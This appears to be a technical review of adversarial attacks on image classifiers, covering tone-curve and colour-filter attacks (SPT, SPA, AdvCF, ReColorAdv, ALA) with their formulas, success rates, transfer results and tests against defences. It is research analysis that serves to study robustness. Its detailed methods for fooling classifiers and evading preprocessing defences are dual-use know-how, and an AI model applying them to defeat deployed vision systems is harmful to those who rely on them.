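| Network | PGD | SPT, fitted to this network | SPT, fitted to undefended A |
|---|---|---|---|
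| A, undefended | 0.00% | 9.74% | 9.74% |
| B, undefended | 0.00% | 9.75% | 9.74% |
| C, undefended | 0.03% | 10.52% | 11.72% |
| D, undefended | 0.09% | 8.93% | 8.92% |
| E, undefended | 0.00% | 9.91% | 10.17% |
| A, adversarially trained | 88.14% | 13.47% | 5.23% |
| B, adversarially trained | 68.07% | 5.10% | 6.97% |
| C, adversarially trained | 73.92% | 4.39% | 7.58% |
| D, adversarially trained | 73.16% | 8.98% | 8.60% |
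| E, adversarially trained | 87.15% | 7.32% | 6.45% |

Against undefended networks, SPT is a weaker attack than PGD, because PGD can tailor its noise to each image and succeeds almost every time. SPT's success rate against the undefended network A is at least 90%. After adversarial training, SPT is the stronger attack, because the training protects the networks from most of the kind of noise used in training but not from a change of tones.

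Results on Fashion-MNIST were similar. SPT reduced accuracy to between 9.2% and 10.5% for the undefended networks and between 5.7% and 10.0% for the adversarially trained ones. Under PGD, the adversarially trained networks were still between 49% and 66% accurate. Their accuracy on unaltered images was already low, between 71% and 77%.

Peng and colleagues also ran the attack of Carlini and Wagner (C&W), which searches for the smallest total change that causes an error. On the adversarially trained MNIST networks, it reduced accuracy to between 4% and 45%, and it did better than SPT against networks B and D. These figures are less reliable than the others because they are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 pictures, and because three adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST networks scored higher under this attack than on unaltered pictures. The claim that SPT beats every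 other method against defended networks therefore holds for PGD but not for C&W.

The paper compares SPT with attacks from a public contest to fool the Madry network, an adversarially trained MNIST classifier named after Aleksander Madry, one of the organisers. SPT cut the accuracy of the white-box Madry network to 9.79%, while the best attack on the leaderboard had left it at 88.79%. On a second network, which contestants had to attack without access, SPT cut accuracy to 9.80%, while the best leaderboard attack had left it at 92.76%.

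Peng and colleagues call the comparison "a bit unfair" because contest entries had to keep their changes small and SPT does not. This is an understatement, since the contest allowed changes of at most 0.3 per pixel and the SPT formula moves every black pixel by 0.5. No SPT image with a black background could have been a valid entry. The contest stopped accepting submissions in May 2022, according to its page, *mnist challenge*. No other researchers appear to have published a test of SPT on newer networks.

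### Transfer between networks

An attack transfers when images made against one model also fool another. The last column of the table shows the networks' accuracies on transferred MNIST images, which are lower than, or only slightly above, their accuracies with curves fitted to each network. PGD images made against network A transferred much less well. The other undefended networks still classified 29% to 46% of them correctly, and the adversarially trained networks 90% to 95%.

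On Fashion-MNIST, however, SPT transferred less well than PGD to undefended networks. PGD images made against network A reduced the accuracy of the other four to between 0.04% and 3%, compared with 10% to 13% for SPT. SPT transferred better only to adversarially trained networks, reducing their accuracy to 10%, compared with 68% to 73% for PGD.

In the MNIST table, the curve fitted to the undefended network A lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained A to 5.23%, while the curve fitted to the adversarially trained A itself lowered it only to 13.47%. Networks D and E show smaller differences in the same direction. This is odd because, if the search found the best curve for a network, a curve fitted to another network should not lower its accuracy further. Part of the explanation may be that SPT maximises the loss rather than the number of errors, and the same curve may not maximise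 both.

A second possible explanation is that the search barely changed the weights. At each step, Adam usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate, which is 0.0001 here. With batches of 100 images, one pass through 60,000 images takes 600 steps, so no weight could move much more than 0.06 from its starting value. With one image per step, a weight could move by up to about 6. Peng and colleagues write that the parameters converge quickly to the "global optimum", the best possible setting. They also report that different starting weights lead to very different images for the same network, as expected if the result depended mainly on the starting weights.

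### One label for nearly every picture

Several of the accuracies are close to a single digit's share of the test set. Peng and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they published how often the undefended MNIST networks assigned each label to the altered pictures. The last column below gives the usual count of each digit among the 10,000 test images.

| Network | Most frequent label | Share of altered pictures with that label | Accuracy | Test images of that digit |
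|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100% | 9.74% | 974 |
| B | 8 | 99.99% | 9.75% | 974 |
| C | 3 | 89.15% | 10.52% | 1,010 |
| D | 5 | 99.93% | 8.93% | 892 |
| E | 2 | 99.13% | 9.91% | 1,032 |

Network A labelled every picture an 8, so it was right on the 974 pictures of an 8. Network B labelled one picture a 5 and the rest 8, and it got exactly one more picture right than Network A, so the picture it labelled 5 must have been a 5. These counts are consistent with *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020), which gives rounded shares for the whole set of 9% for fives, 11% for ones and 10% for each other digit.

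SPT reduced accuracy only to around 10% where PGD reduced it to zero, because a universal curve can make a network give every picture the same label. The pictures that belong to that class are then still classified correctly. On Fashion-MNIST, where each class has 1,000 test pictures, they make up exactly 10% of the test set. Network A classified all altered Fashion-MNIST pictures as bags and scored 10.00%. In the transfer tests on that set, eight of nine accuracies lie within 0.02 percentage points of 10%.

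The Madry results fit the same pattern. By the usual count, the MNIST test set has 980 zeros, so a network that labeled every image 0 would score 9.80%. This matches the second network's accuracy, and 9.79% is one fewer correct image. But the published label shares do not cover these networks, and other mixtures of labels could produce the same accuracies.

Not every network collapsed in this way. Undefended network B spread its answers for altered Fashion-MNIST pictures over nearly all the classes, with 37% on T-shirts and 26% on bags, and scored 9.18%. The adversarially trained MNIST networks are even clearer exceptions. The rarest digit makes up about 8.9% of MNIST and the most common about 11.4%, so a network that ignores the picture will score between these values, whether it always gives the same answer or mixes several at random. Of the ten accuracies for adversarially trained networks,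 seven are well below this range and one, 13.47%, is well above it.

The lowest accuracy, 4.39%, means that network C got 439 digits right, fewer than half as many as if it had answered 5 every time. It could be wrong that often only if its answers depended on the digit, so it still detected something about the shapes but usually gave them the wrong label. Label shares for these networks would show which digits they confused.

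### Attack or distribution shift

Peng and colleagues attribute SPT's success to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives. Networks are trained on the assumption that both come from the same source, and an MNIST network is trained only on white digits on black. The researchers suspect that, on unfamiliar images, networks rely mainly on the distribution of pixel values and make little use of detailed structure. As evidence, they note that images of different digits with similar brightness often received the same label.

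The first layer of such a network suggests how this might happen. In Network A, each filter in this layer covers a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. During training, a patch of background contained only zeros and added nothing to a filter's output. After the attack, the same patch contains 25 values of 0.5, which changes the output by half the sum of the filter's weights. This change occurs throughout the background of every altered picture. If it is large enough to outweigh the differences between digits, all pictures get the same label. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it experimentally.

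Distribution shift would also explain the high transfer. Networks trained on the same black-and-white digits have not learned to handle grey backgrounds, so one curve could fool them all without their sharing a more specific weakness. They need not make the same mistake either. The transfer accuracies suggest that the curve fitted to network A made network B classify images as 8 (9.74% accuracy) and network D classify them as 5 (8.92%).

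SPT still qualifies as an attack. If people still read a 7 and the network classifies it as an 8, the picture is an adversarial example in the ordinary sense, even if 9,000 others fail in the same way. It is unclear how much the fitting contributes. Peng and colleagues report no control experiment with random weights, or with the original digits on plain grey, which would show whether accuracy also falls to 10% without any search. Large drops are possible without search, since Huang and Huang's fixed contrast reductions halved the average accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

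All five adversarially trained networks did worse than a constant answer would, even on the curve fitted to the undefended network A. Their systematic errors can therefore occur without a search against the network being tested, which again suggests that the shift in tones is the main cause.

Fitting a curve to each picture would separate the two effects better. If a second curve made network A classify every picture as a 3, an attacker could apply it to the eights and the original curve to all other digits, and the network would misclassify every picture. This attack depends on choosing between curves, which a universal curve does not allow.

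In practice, someone who can change a scanner's settings could use a universal curve to disable a digit reader, but could not use it to turn a chosen 3 into an 8 unless the curve made the network read every digit as an 8, which an operator would quickly notice. Peng and colleagues describe an objective for targeted attacks, which aim at a particular wrong label, but give no results for it.

The only evidence that people can still read the images is a set of printed examples, with no test on human raters. The digits may well meet the weakest standard of plausibility, that people give the same label as before. But a digit on a grey background would stand out at once among ordinary MNIST images, so SPT does not meet the stricter standard of arousing no suspicion in that setting.

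### Colour images and a limit on the change

Peng and colleagues state that their idea also applies to colour images, as did an earlier attack that shifted hue and saturation, but they concede that in preliminary experiments a high success rate on colour images came "at the expense of images being less discriminable and authentic". The formula gives reasons to expect this. Photographs contain the full range of tones from black to white, so a curve that changes direction will reverse shading that people use to judge form. The jump from black to mid-grey also washes out the shadows. These problems don't show on MNIST because it has so few tones between black and white.

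*Structure Matters* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by much the same group, acknowledges that SPT's uncontrolled distortion may lead to unnatural images, and replaces the sum of power functions with a table. Its structure-preserving attack, SPA, divides the range of pixel values into 255 intervals and adds the same learned offset to every pixel in an interval. A colour image has a separate table for each of its three channels, or 765 offsets in all. SPA fits the offsets to each image and limits their size to 0.4 on MNIST and to 20 levels on CIFAR-10, where the usual limit is 8.

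SPA is therefore a norm-bounded attack with a larger bound, and the requirement that similar tones move together is meant to justify the extra size. That requirement is weaker than it sounds, because neighbouring intervals can move in opposite directions, so two tones one level apart may end up about 40 levels apart on CIFAR-10. The only evidence that the results look natural is again a set of printed examples.

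SPA lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks more than PGD did, which Peng and colleagues attribute to SPA's larger bound. The two attacks were about equally strong against undefended networks. On MNIST, the bound weakened SPA considerably. In a black-box test, accuracy was still 54% after they raised the bound to 0.5, whereas the unbounded SPT curve had reduced accuracy to below 9% on every adversarially trained network it transferred to. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different networks.

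They also report that SPA's transferability on CIFAR-10 was 28.5% higher than PGD's. They measure transferability as the inverse of the average gap in accuracy between the network used to make the images and the networks tested on them. An attack that fails equally on all networks would get an excellent score, so a high score means little unless the accuracies are also low.

In a more informative experiment, they varied the size limit and the number of intervals separately. Raising the limit steadily strengthened the attack, both on the network under attack and on others. Adding intervals helped only slightly beyond a certain number and tended to reduce transfer. They conclude that the size of the change matters more than the flexibility of the curve, again citing distribution shift as the reason. If they are right, an attacker gains more from large tonal changes than from a finely shaped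 curve, and using a single universal curve weakens the attack less than one might expect.

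## The adversarial colour filter: one tone curve per colour channel

SPA's tables let two neighbouring tones move in opposite directions, which can reverse the shading in a photograph. Someone who edits a picture with a "curves" tool normally avoids this by drawing a curve that only rises. In *A Differentiable Color Filter for Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) built an attack that fits three such monotone curves to each picture, one each for red, green and blue. They did this partly so that people could filter a photograph before sharing it online and make unwanted classifiers misread it. Many people already filter the photographs they share.

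The attack has changed its name twice. The first manuscript (2020) called it Adversarial Color Filtering (AdvCF). The conference version (2020) and a longer paper, *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space* (2020), called it Adversarial Color Enhancement (ACE). A revision of the longer paper, *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, returned to AdvCF and added a user study.

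### The curve

AdvCF borrows its curve from earlier research on automatic photo retouching. The input range from 0 to 1 is split into K segments of equal width, and each segment has a positive parameter θ. An input x in segment k becomes

F(x) = (θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁)/S + (K·x − (k − 1))·θₖ/S, where S = θ₁ + … + θ_K.

The first term adds up the rises of all the segments below x. In the second term, K·x − (k − 1) is the fraction of segment k that lies below x. Dividing by S makes the rises sum to 1, so black stays black and white stays white. If all parameters are equal, the curve is a straight line and the picture does not change.

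If a curve has four segments with normalised parameters 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, each parameter is the rise of its segment. Each segment is 0.25 wide, so its slope is four times its parameter.

| Input range | Rise | Slope | Output range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 to 1 |

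An input of 0.5 lies at the end of the second segment and becomes 0.1 + (4 × 0.5 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.3. An input of 0.6 becomes 0.3 + (4 × 0.6 − 2) × 0.3 = 0.42. This curve is close to a gamma curve with an exponent of 1.74, which turns 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 into 0.09, 0.30 and 0.61. With enough segments, the filter can approximate any gamma curve, as well as curves that darken shadows and brighten highlights.

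Because each channel has its own curve, AdvCF can also tint a picture. If the example curve acts on blue alone, a grey of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), which is yellowish. With the usual 64 segments per channel, the attacker adjusts 192 parameters, far fewer than the 268,203 values in a colour picture of 299 × 299 pixels, the size used in the main experiments.

### Fitting the curves to a picture

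The attack minimises a loss that Carlini and Wagner introduced for their own attack:

L = max(Z_l − max_{i≠l} Z_i, −κ).

Here, l is the original label, and Z_i is the classifier's logit for label i, the score before conversion to a probability. The difference is positive while l has the highest logit and negative once another label's logit is higher. The constant κ is the lead over l beyond which a further increase no longer improves the attack's objective.

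All parameters start at 1/K, which leaves the picture unchanged. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the parameters.
2. Replace θ with θ − α·g/‖g‖₂, a step of fixed length α against the gradient.
3. Clip every parameter to the range from 1/K to B/K.
4. Apply the new curves to the original picture.

B is the bound on the parameters. The papers write it as ε, the usual symbol for a bound on pixel changes. In the revised paper's main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used up to 100 iterations with α = 1, K = 64 and B = 16.

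Differentiating the formula shows that raising θⱼ changes the output at a rate of (1 − F(x))/S for tones above segment j and −F(x)/S for tones below it. Tones above the segment therefore become brighter, tones below it become darker, and contrast inside it increases. Every parameter starts at its lower limit, so at first it can only rise. A segment becomes flatter when other parameters rise and increase S.

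### Bounding the parameters instead of the pixels

The clipping step keeps the steepest segment of each channel's curve at most B times as steep as the flattest. With K = 64 and B = 16, slopes can range from about 0.06 to 13. Tones one level apart may end up 13 levels apart, or about 16 levels may merge into one, but the order of tones never reverses.

This bound also limits how much a pixel can change, although the papers do not derive that limit. The picture brightens most when the lowest segments have the largest parameters and all the others have the smallest. If the lowest fraction p of the segments has the largest parameters, the tone p becomes Bp/(Bp + 1 − p). The change is greatest at p = 1/(1 + √B), where it equals (√B − 1)/(√B + 1). The limit for darkening is the same.

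| Bound B | Largest possible change (levels out of 255) |
|---|---|
| 1.13 | 8 |
| 2 | 44 |
| 4 | 85 |
| 8 | 122 |
| 16 | 153 |
| 64 | 198 |

These values assume many segments. AdvCF would have to keep B at about 1.13 to satisfy the usual CIFAR-10 bound. At B = 16, it can raise a dark value of 0.2 to a bright 0.8. In practice, Zhao and colleagues measured a largest change of about 90 levels on average at this setting. Such a loose limit on B does little to keep pictures plausible. Their plausibility depends on the shape of the curves and on equal values in a channel changing together.

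Using one bound for all pictures also fails to account for their content. A blanket can plausibly be almost any colour, unlike a cat. In one extension, Zhao and colleagues used a segmentation model to find the cat and the blanket in a picture and fitted separate curves to them, with a tighter constraint on the cat. The result looked more realistic, but the change was no longer global. They also suggested allowing larger changes in the range where most of a picture's colours lie.

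The original attack added a penalty, λ·Σ(θᵢ − 1/K)², to the loss to pull each parameter towards its starting value, but it set no hard bound. The table shows its results for 64 segments on 505 pictures. The attacker had access only to Inception-V3, and the last two columns show transfer to other networks.

| λ | Average largest change (levels) | Inception-V3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
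| 0 | 90 | 93.9% | 36.0% | 31.7% |
| 5 | 46 | 93.2% | 24.0% | 20.4% |
| 10 | 41 | 92.4% | 20.8% | 16.4% |

With no penalty (λ = 0), AdvCF transferred best but produced excessive colours. Raising λ to 5 halved the colour change and barely affected white-box success, but cut transfer success by about a third. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that the size of a tonal change matters more for transfer than the flexibility of the curve. *Natural Color Fool* similarly attributes the limited black-box success of colour attacks to the constraints that keep pictures natural.

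### ReColorAdv and the limit on each colour

ReColorAdv, the attack by Laidlaw and Feizi, uses one function that maps each colour to a new colour, so the new red value can depend on the old red, green and blue values together. AdvCF has to map a red value of 0.8 to the same new value in an orange (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) and in a light grey (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), whereas ReColorAdv can change one of these colours without changing the other.

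The attacker sets the function's output at points on a three-dimensional grid of colours, 25 × 25 × 25 for red, green and blue. For a colour between grid points, the function takes a weighted average of the eight surrounding outputs. Laidlaw and Feizi minimise a Carlini-Wagner loss plus a smoothness term,

0.05 · Σ ‖(f(gⱼ) − gⱼ) − (f(gₖ) − gₖ)‖₂,

where the sum runs over neighbouring grid points gⱼ and gₖ. The term grows when similar colours shift in different ways. A separate hard limit allows each channel of a grid colour to move by at most 0.1, or about 25 levels.

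This hard limit is again a bound on pixel change. The shift of any colour is a weighted average of the shifts at the surrounding grid points, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Every picture that ReColorAdv can produce in this setting thus satisfies an ordinary norm bound of 0.1. The attack cannot produce many of the other pictures within that bound, because it applies the same function to every pixel. On a picture with a full range of greys, it could use a gamma exponent of 1.2 but not 2.

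Without the smoothness term, the attack could shift many of the colours in a CIFAR-10 picture almost independently, even though it applies one shared function, because the grid has 15,625 points with three numbers each and the picture has only 1,024 pixels. Laidlaw and Feizi found that when the grid was too fine along the lightness axis, the attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple, so they made the grid coarser in that direction.

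That problem arose in CIELUV, a colour space that separates lightness from colour and in which distances roughly match perceived differences. The limit there is 0.06 along each axis, after scaling to the range from 0 to 1. They describe this as 6 units of lightness and 3 along each of the two colour axes, but their scaling formula gives 12 along each colour axis. The limit still applies to each pixel's colour, though the corresponding change in red, green or blue can be much larger. When Zhao and colleagues ran ReColorAdv with a limit of 16/255, the largest change to an RGB value averaged 64 levels.

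### Success rates and transfer

The main experiments used 1,000 pictures from a set that has the same classes as ImageNet and was made for a 2017 contest on adversarial attacks. With full access to the network, AdvCF fooled AlexNet on 99.5% of pictures, ResNet-50 on 96.8%, VGG-19 on 95.7%, DenseNet-121 on 94.9% and Inception-V3 on 88.7%. These networks date from 2012 to 2017. Pictures made against the other four networks fooled Inception-V3 only 15.5% to 17.2% of the time.

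A looser bound and more segments both raised the success rate. Against Inception-V3, it rose from 80.0% with 32 segments and B = 8 to 88.7% with 64 segments and B = 16, though this comparison changes both settings at once. With eight segments, the attack ran 25% faster, but its success rate fell by 15%.

More segments help only if the attacker uses gradients. When Zhao and colleagues instead drew the parameters at random within the bound, the attack did much worse, even with ten times as many trials, and adding segments reduced its success further. They attribute this to the size of the search space. Averaging probably contributes too. If 64 parameters are drawn uniformly between 1/K and 16/K, the high and low values largely cancel, and the output for mid-grey typically moves by only about 8 levels, compared with about 32 for four segments.

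They compared AdvCF with other attacks, tuning each one to transfer about as well as AdvCF. I-FGSM is an iterative norm-bounded attack similar to PGD. cAdv uses a neural network to recolour a greyscale copy of the picture, with some of the original colours as hints. ColorFool (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) shifts the colours of different regions at random. It restricts sensitive regions, such as people, sky, vegetation and water, to ranges of natural colours and lets the other regions take any colour (*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, 2020).

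| Attack | Inception-V3 (white-box) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 10 |
| cAdv | 93.0% | 58.6% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 34.2% | 15 |
| ReColorAdv | 90.0% | 56.5% | 36.8% | 37.0% | 30.3% | 15 |
| ColorFool | 60.2% | 69.6% | 41.6% | 27.2% | 29.3% | 40 |
| AdvCF | 88.7% | 62.1% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 30.3% | 12 |

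The tuning worked for the last three networks but not for AlexNet, which the colour attacks fooled about twice as often as I-FGSM did. On the other three, I-FGSM needed a bound of 16 levels to match AdvCF. In the earlier version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues had limited I-FGSM to 2 levels and reported a large advantage for colour attacks. At that limit, only 5% to 6% of I-FGSM's pictures fooled those three networks. Much of the reported advantage came from the larger changes that the colour attacks made. Zhao and colleagues can still claim that AdvCF makes large changes without visible noise.

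The attack also works on other tasks. On 600 photographs of privacy-sensitive scenes, its white-box success rate was at least 98% against all four scene classifiers. Any wrong label counts as a success in these tests, because colour attacks rarely produce a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker.

### Imitating photo filters

A variant of AdvCF steers the picture towards the look of a popular photo filter. It minimises

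L + λ·‖F(x) − x_filter‖²,

where x_filter is the same picture after an ordinary Instagram-style filter and λ is 0.0001. The search still starts from the unaltered picture, so the whole edit remains a set of three curves.

Zhao and colleagues imitated two filters, Nashville and Toaster. The classifier was 95.1% accurate on the original pictures. The plain filters lowered its accuracy to 86.2% and 87.8%, and the adversarial versions lowered it to 8.7% and 8.5%. Most of the errors therefore came from the optimisation, not the style.

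The style-guided pictures transferred less well. Those made against Inception-V3 fooled ResNet-50 in about 21% of cases, compared with 37% for the unguided attack in the same experiment. Someone who used style guidance to protect a photograph from an unknown classifier would therefore get a more attractive picture but weaker protection.

The guided attack was also much weaker against NIMA, a network that scores the aesthetic quality of photographs. The aim was to make NIMA rate good photographs as poor. AdvCF succeeded on 25.6% of pictures with the Nashville style and 39.3% with Toaster, while I-FGSM succeeded on all of them, even with a bound of one level. The plain filters succeeded on fewer than 2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that NIMA has learned to assess overall colour reliably because aesthetic quality depends on it. If so, a network's vulnerability to tone curves depends partly on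 what its training task required it to learn about tones.

### Resistance to simple defences

A defender can process every picture before classifying it to try to disrupt any attack. Zhao and colleagues tested several such steps on pictures made to fool Inception-V3. The attacks did not take the defence into account. The table gives the share of misclassified pictures after each step, and its last row shows the errors each step causes on unattacked pictures. ReColorAdv and cAdv have looser limits here than in their original papers.

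| Attack | No defence | Strong JPEG compression | 5 × 5 median filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (2 levels) | 99.1% | 25.7% | 39.4% | 83.8% |
| ReColorAdv | 89.2% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 22.6% |
| cAdv | 99.3% | 62.7% | 72.5% | 33.1% |
| AdvCF | 88.7% | 46.8% | 65.9% | 30.9% |
| Unattacked pictures | – | 9.0% | 28.0% | 14.9% |

AdvCF survived compression and smoothing better than faint noise did, as expected of a change that covers large areas. Mild JPEG compression barely alters a picture's overall tones, yet it still reduced AdvCF's success rate to 50.1%. Perhaps many of the attacked pictures were only just misclassified, and a small disturbance restored the correct label. An attacker could counter this by requiring a larger margin between the wrong label's score and the correct label's.

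Greyscale conversion was the most effective of these defences against AdvCF. The usual conversion formula gives blue a weight of only about 11%. In the earlier example, a curve lowered a grey pixel's blue value from 0.5 to 0.3, a change of 51 levels. In the greyscale picture, this becomes a change of 6 levels.

This protection may not last if the attacker knows about the conversion. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on greyscale pictures and attacked it with ReColorAdv, accounting for the conversion. The classifier's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 4.1%, little better than the colour version's 3.0%. An AdvCF attacker could similarly move all three curves together, which changes brightness as well as colour.

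### Training against the filter

Zhao and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on AdvCF pictures made with 64 segments and B = 8, and compared it with a network trained on norm-bounded noise of up to 8 levels. The table shows each network's accuracy under each attack.

| Adversarial training | No attack | I-FGSM | AdvCF | ColorFool | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 7.8% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.2% |
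| On norm-bounded noise | 86.7% | 49.6% | 16.5% | 0.7% | 20.1% |
| On AdvCF | 87.2% | 5.5% | 54.0% | 42.4% | 8.5% |

Training on AdvCF raised accuracy under AdvCF from 7.1% to 54.0%. It also helped considerably against ColorFool, which the network had never seen, but gave no protection against norm-bounded noise. A network trained on such noise was more vulnerable to ColorFool than one with no adversarial training.

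The 54.0% is the accuracy against an attack with the same settings as in training. Accuracy was lower against attacks with looser bounds or more segments, but stayed far above 7.1% in every setting tested. These accuracies are empirical, so a stronger search could lower them further.

ReColorAdv was the only colour attack against which training on noise worked better than training on AdvCF. Laidlaw and Feizi's own results show the same pattern more strongly. Against the RGB version of ReColorAdv, a network trained on noise of up to 8 levels was 74.9% accurate, while one trained on the CIELUV version of ReColorAdv was 43.5% accurate. Against the CIELUV version, they were 50.6% and 45.8% accurate. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to ReColorAdv's changes being more localised than AdvCF's. ReColorAdv's limit on how far each colour can change is probably another reason, since it keeps the pictures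 closer to those that norm-based training covers.

In Laidlaw and Feizi's table, one adversarially trained classifier was 17.2% accurate under ReColorAdv alone and 3.6% under the combined attack.

### Which pictures people preferred

In the user study, Zhao and colleagues compared four colour attacks on 222 pictures, each of which had fooled at least one of the black-box networks under every attack. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw each original above two attacked versions. They imagined sharing the picture on social media and chose the version they found more acceptable.

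Some questions checked whether the workers were paying attention. The researchers kept the judgements of 262 of the 346 workers, using the ten most reliable for each picture. The table shows which attack workers preferred in each pairing, and how often.

| Pairing | Preferred attack | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCF and ColorFool | AdvCF | 60.1% |
| AdvCF and ReColorAdv | ReColorAdv | 67.1% |
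| AdvCF and cAdv | cAdv | 68.0% |
| ColorFool and ReColorAdv | ReColorAdv | 69.7% |
| ColorFool and cAdv | cAdv | 74.0% |
| ReColorAdv and cAdv | cAdv | 55.7% |

AdvCF beat ColorFool but lost to ReColorAdv and cAdv in about two comparisons out of three. With roughly 2,220 judgements per pair, gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, so a simple, monotone curve did not guarantee the most acceptable picture. Zhao and colleagues attribute ReColorAdv's better result to the fact that it limits colour more tightly than lightness, which makes pictures look faded instead of oddly coloured. AdvCF did well against cAdv only when its colours suited the objects in the picture, and a curve for each channel cannot take the objects into account. The attack in *ALA* (2022) avoids such colour changes by adjusting only lightness.

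The study ranks the attacks, but it does not show whether any of the pictures were acceptable, because workers had to choose one of the two altered versions even if they would have rejected both. They also saw the original, so they may have penalised a colour shift that nobody would notice without the comparison. Fazlija and colleagues later collected ratings on a larger scale.

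## Lightness curves and learned filters

AdvCF can tint a picture because it adjusts the red, green and blue curves separately. The Adversarial Lightness Attack (ALA) avoids most tints by changing only how light or dark each pixel is. FilterFool trains a neural network to imitate a familiar photo edit, such as gamma correction, while making the classifier fail. Its pictures look as if someone had applied a tone curve, but most of the classifier's errors come from something other than the change in tone.

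### A curve for lightness alone

*ALA*, by Liangru Sun, Felix Juefei-Xu and colleagues, converts the picture to Lab, a colour space with one channel for lightness (L) and two for colour (a and b). It applies a curve to L, leaves a and b unchanged, and converts the result back to red, green and blue for the classifier.

The curve has the same piecewise-linear form as AdvCF's, with T segments and a parameter θ for the slope of each. Sun and colleagues fit it between the darkest and lightest values that the picture already contains, L_min and L_max, since values near 0 or 1 can look under- or overexposed. If F is AdvCF's formula with these parameters, a lightness x becomes

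L_min + (L_max − L_min) · F(u), where u = (x − L_min)/(L_max − L_min).

Keeping a and b fixed while changing the lightness does not always preserve the colour. Pure yellow has a lightness of about 97 on Lab's scale from 0 to 100. At a lightness of 50 with the same a and b, it would need a negative amount of blue light, which no screen can produce. The conversion back to RGB has to clip such values, which changes the colour. Muted colours can change more in lightness before they need clipping.

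### Reversing light and shade

Sun and colleagues drop AdvCF's requirement that every θ be positive. The published version of *ALA* (2023) calls the result "unconstrained enhancement" of the relationship between light and shade. The researchers argue that viewers have no original to compare with, and that adding a lamp to a real scene can make a dark area brighter than its surroundings.

Take a picture with lightness values from 0.25 to 0.75 and a curve of four segments with parameters 2, 1, −1 and 2:

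| Original lightness | New lightness |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 0.625 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 |

The third segment slopes down, so it reverses the order of the tones 0.50 and 0.625. The lamp argument fits this only loosely, because a lamp brightens one part of a scene, whereas the curve reverses these two tones wherever they occur. With the 64 segments that Sun and colleagues use, a single falling segment reverses a band of tones only about four levels wide in a picture with the full range. A larger reversal needs several falling segments in a row.

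Negative parameters can also push lightness values outside the original range. With parameters 3, 2, −2 and 1, the middle tone of the same picture rises to 0.875, above the original maximum of 0.75. The formula keeps a rising curve between L_min and L_max, but a curve that changes direction can leave that range unless the code clips the result.

### The regularisation and the search

Without further restraint, the attack tends to flatten parts of the curve. Many neighbouring tones then become one tone, which looks like overexposure. Sun and colleagues counter this with a regularisation term, an addition to the loss that rewards steep segments:

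L_R = −(1/T) · Σⱼ |θⱼ|.

The attack minimises L_C&W + β·L_R, where L_C&W is the Carlini–Wagner loss that AdvCF also uses and β is 0.3 in the main experiments. As in AdvCF, each of the 100 iterations moves θ a fixed distance against the gradient, here 0.5. The search starts from random parameters between −0.2 and 0.8. It continues after the first success and keeps the most recent picture that fools the network.

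The regularisation term L_R evens out the slopes indirectly, by pushing every parameter away from zero by the same amount. The curve depends only on the ratios between the parameters, so multiplying them all by ten would also lower L_R, but without changing the picture. Once the wrong label leads by the required margin, the Carlini–Wagner loss is flat, and the whole step goes to the regularisation. Each of the 64 parameters then moves by 0.5/8, or about 0.06. After 20 such steps, parameters of 0.1 and 0.7 become 1.35 and 1.95, so the steeper segment goes from seven times as steep as the other to about 1.4 times.

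A parameter of −0.1 becomes −1.35 over the same steps. Because the formula uses an absolute value, the term turns a slight reversal of light and shade into a strong one. Sun and colleagues accept this on the assumption that small changes to the order of tones arouse no suspicion, but they do not test that assumption separately.

### Results on ImageNet and Places-365

Sun and colleagues attacked 3,000 ImageNet pictures, three from each class. The table gives results for pictures made to fool ResNet50, which were also tested on two other networks. LPIPS compares two pictures by their features inside a neural network and is 0 for identical ones. NIQE scores a single picture by how far its statistics depart from those of natural photographs. Lower is better for both measures.

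| Attack | ResNet50 (white-box) | VGG19 | MobileNet-v2 | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (2 levels) | 92.9% | 4.8% | 6.8% | 0.005 | 47.5 |
| ColorFool | 90.6% | 31.5% | 36.9% | 0.208 | 44.6 |
| AdvCF | 96.8% | 61.7% | 58.0% | 0.297 | 41.6 |
| EdgeFool | 99.3% | 34.1% | 32.6% | 0.127 | 38.7 |
| FilterFool | 100.0% | 43.8% | 37.8% | 0.111 | 39.7 |
| ALA | 97.5% | 44.1% | 43.4% | 0.124 | 28.6 |

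ALA fooled the network under attack about as often as AdvCF did, and its images stayed much closer to the originals, but AdvCF's images fooled other networks more often. FilterFool matched ALA on several measures but took more than 100 hours, compared with about five for ALA.

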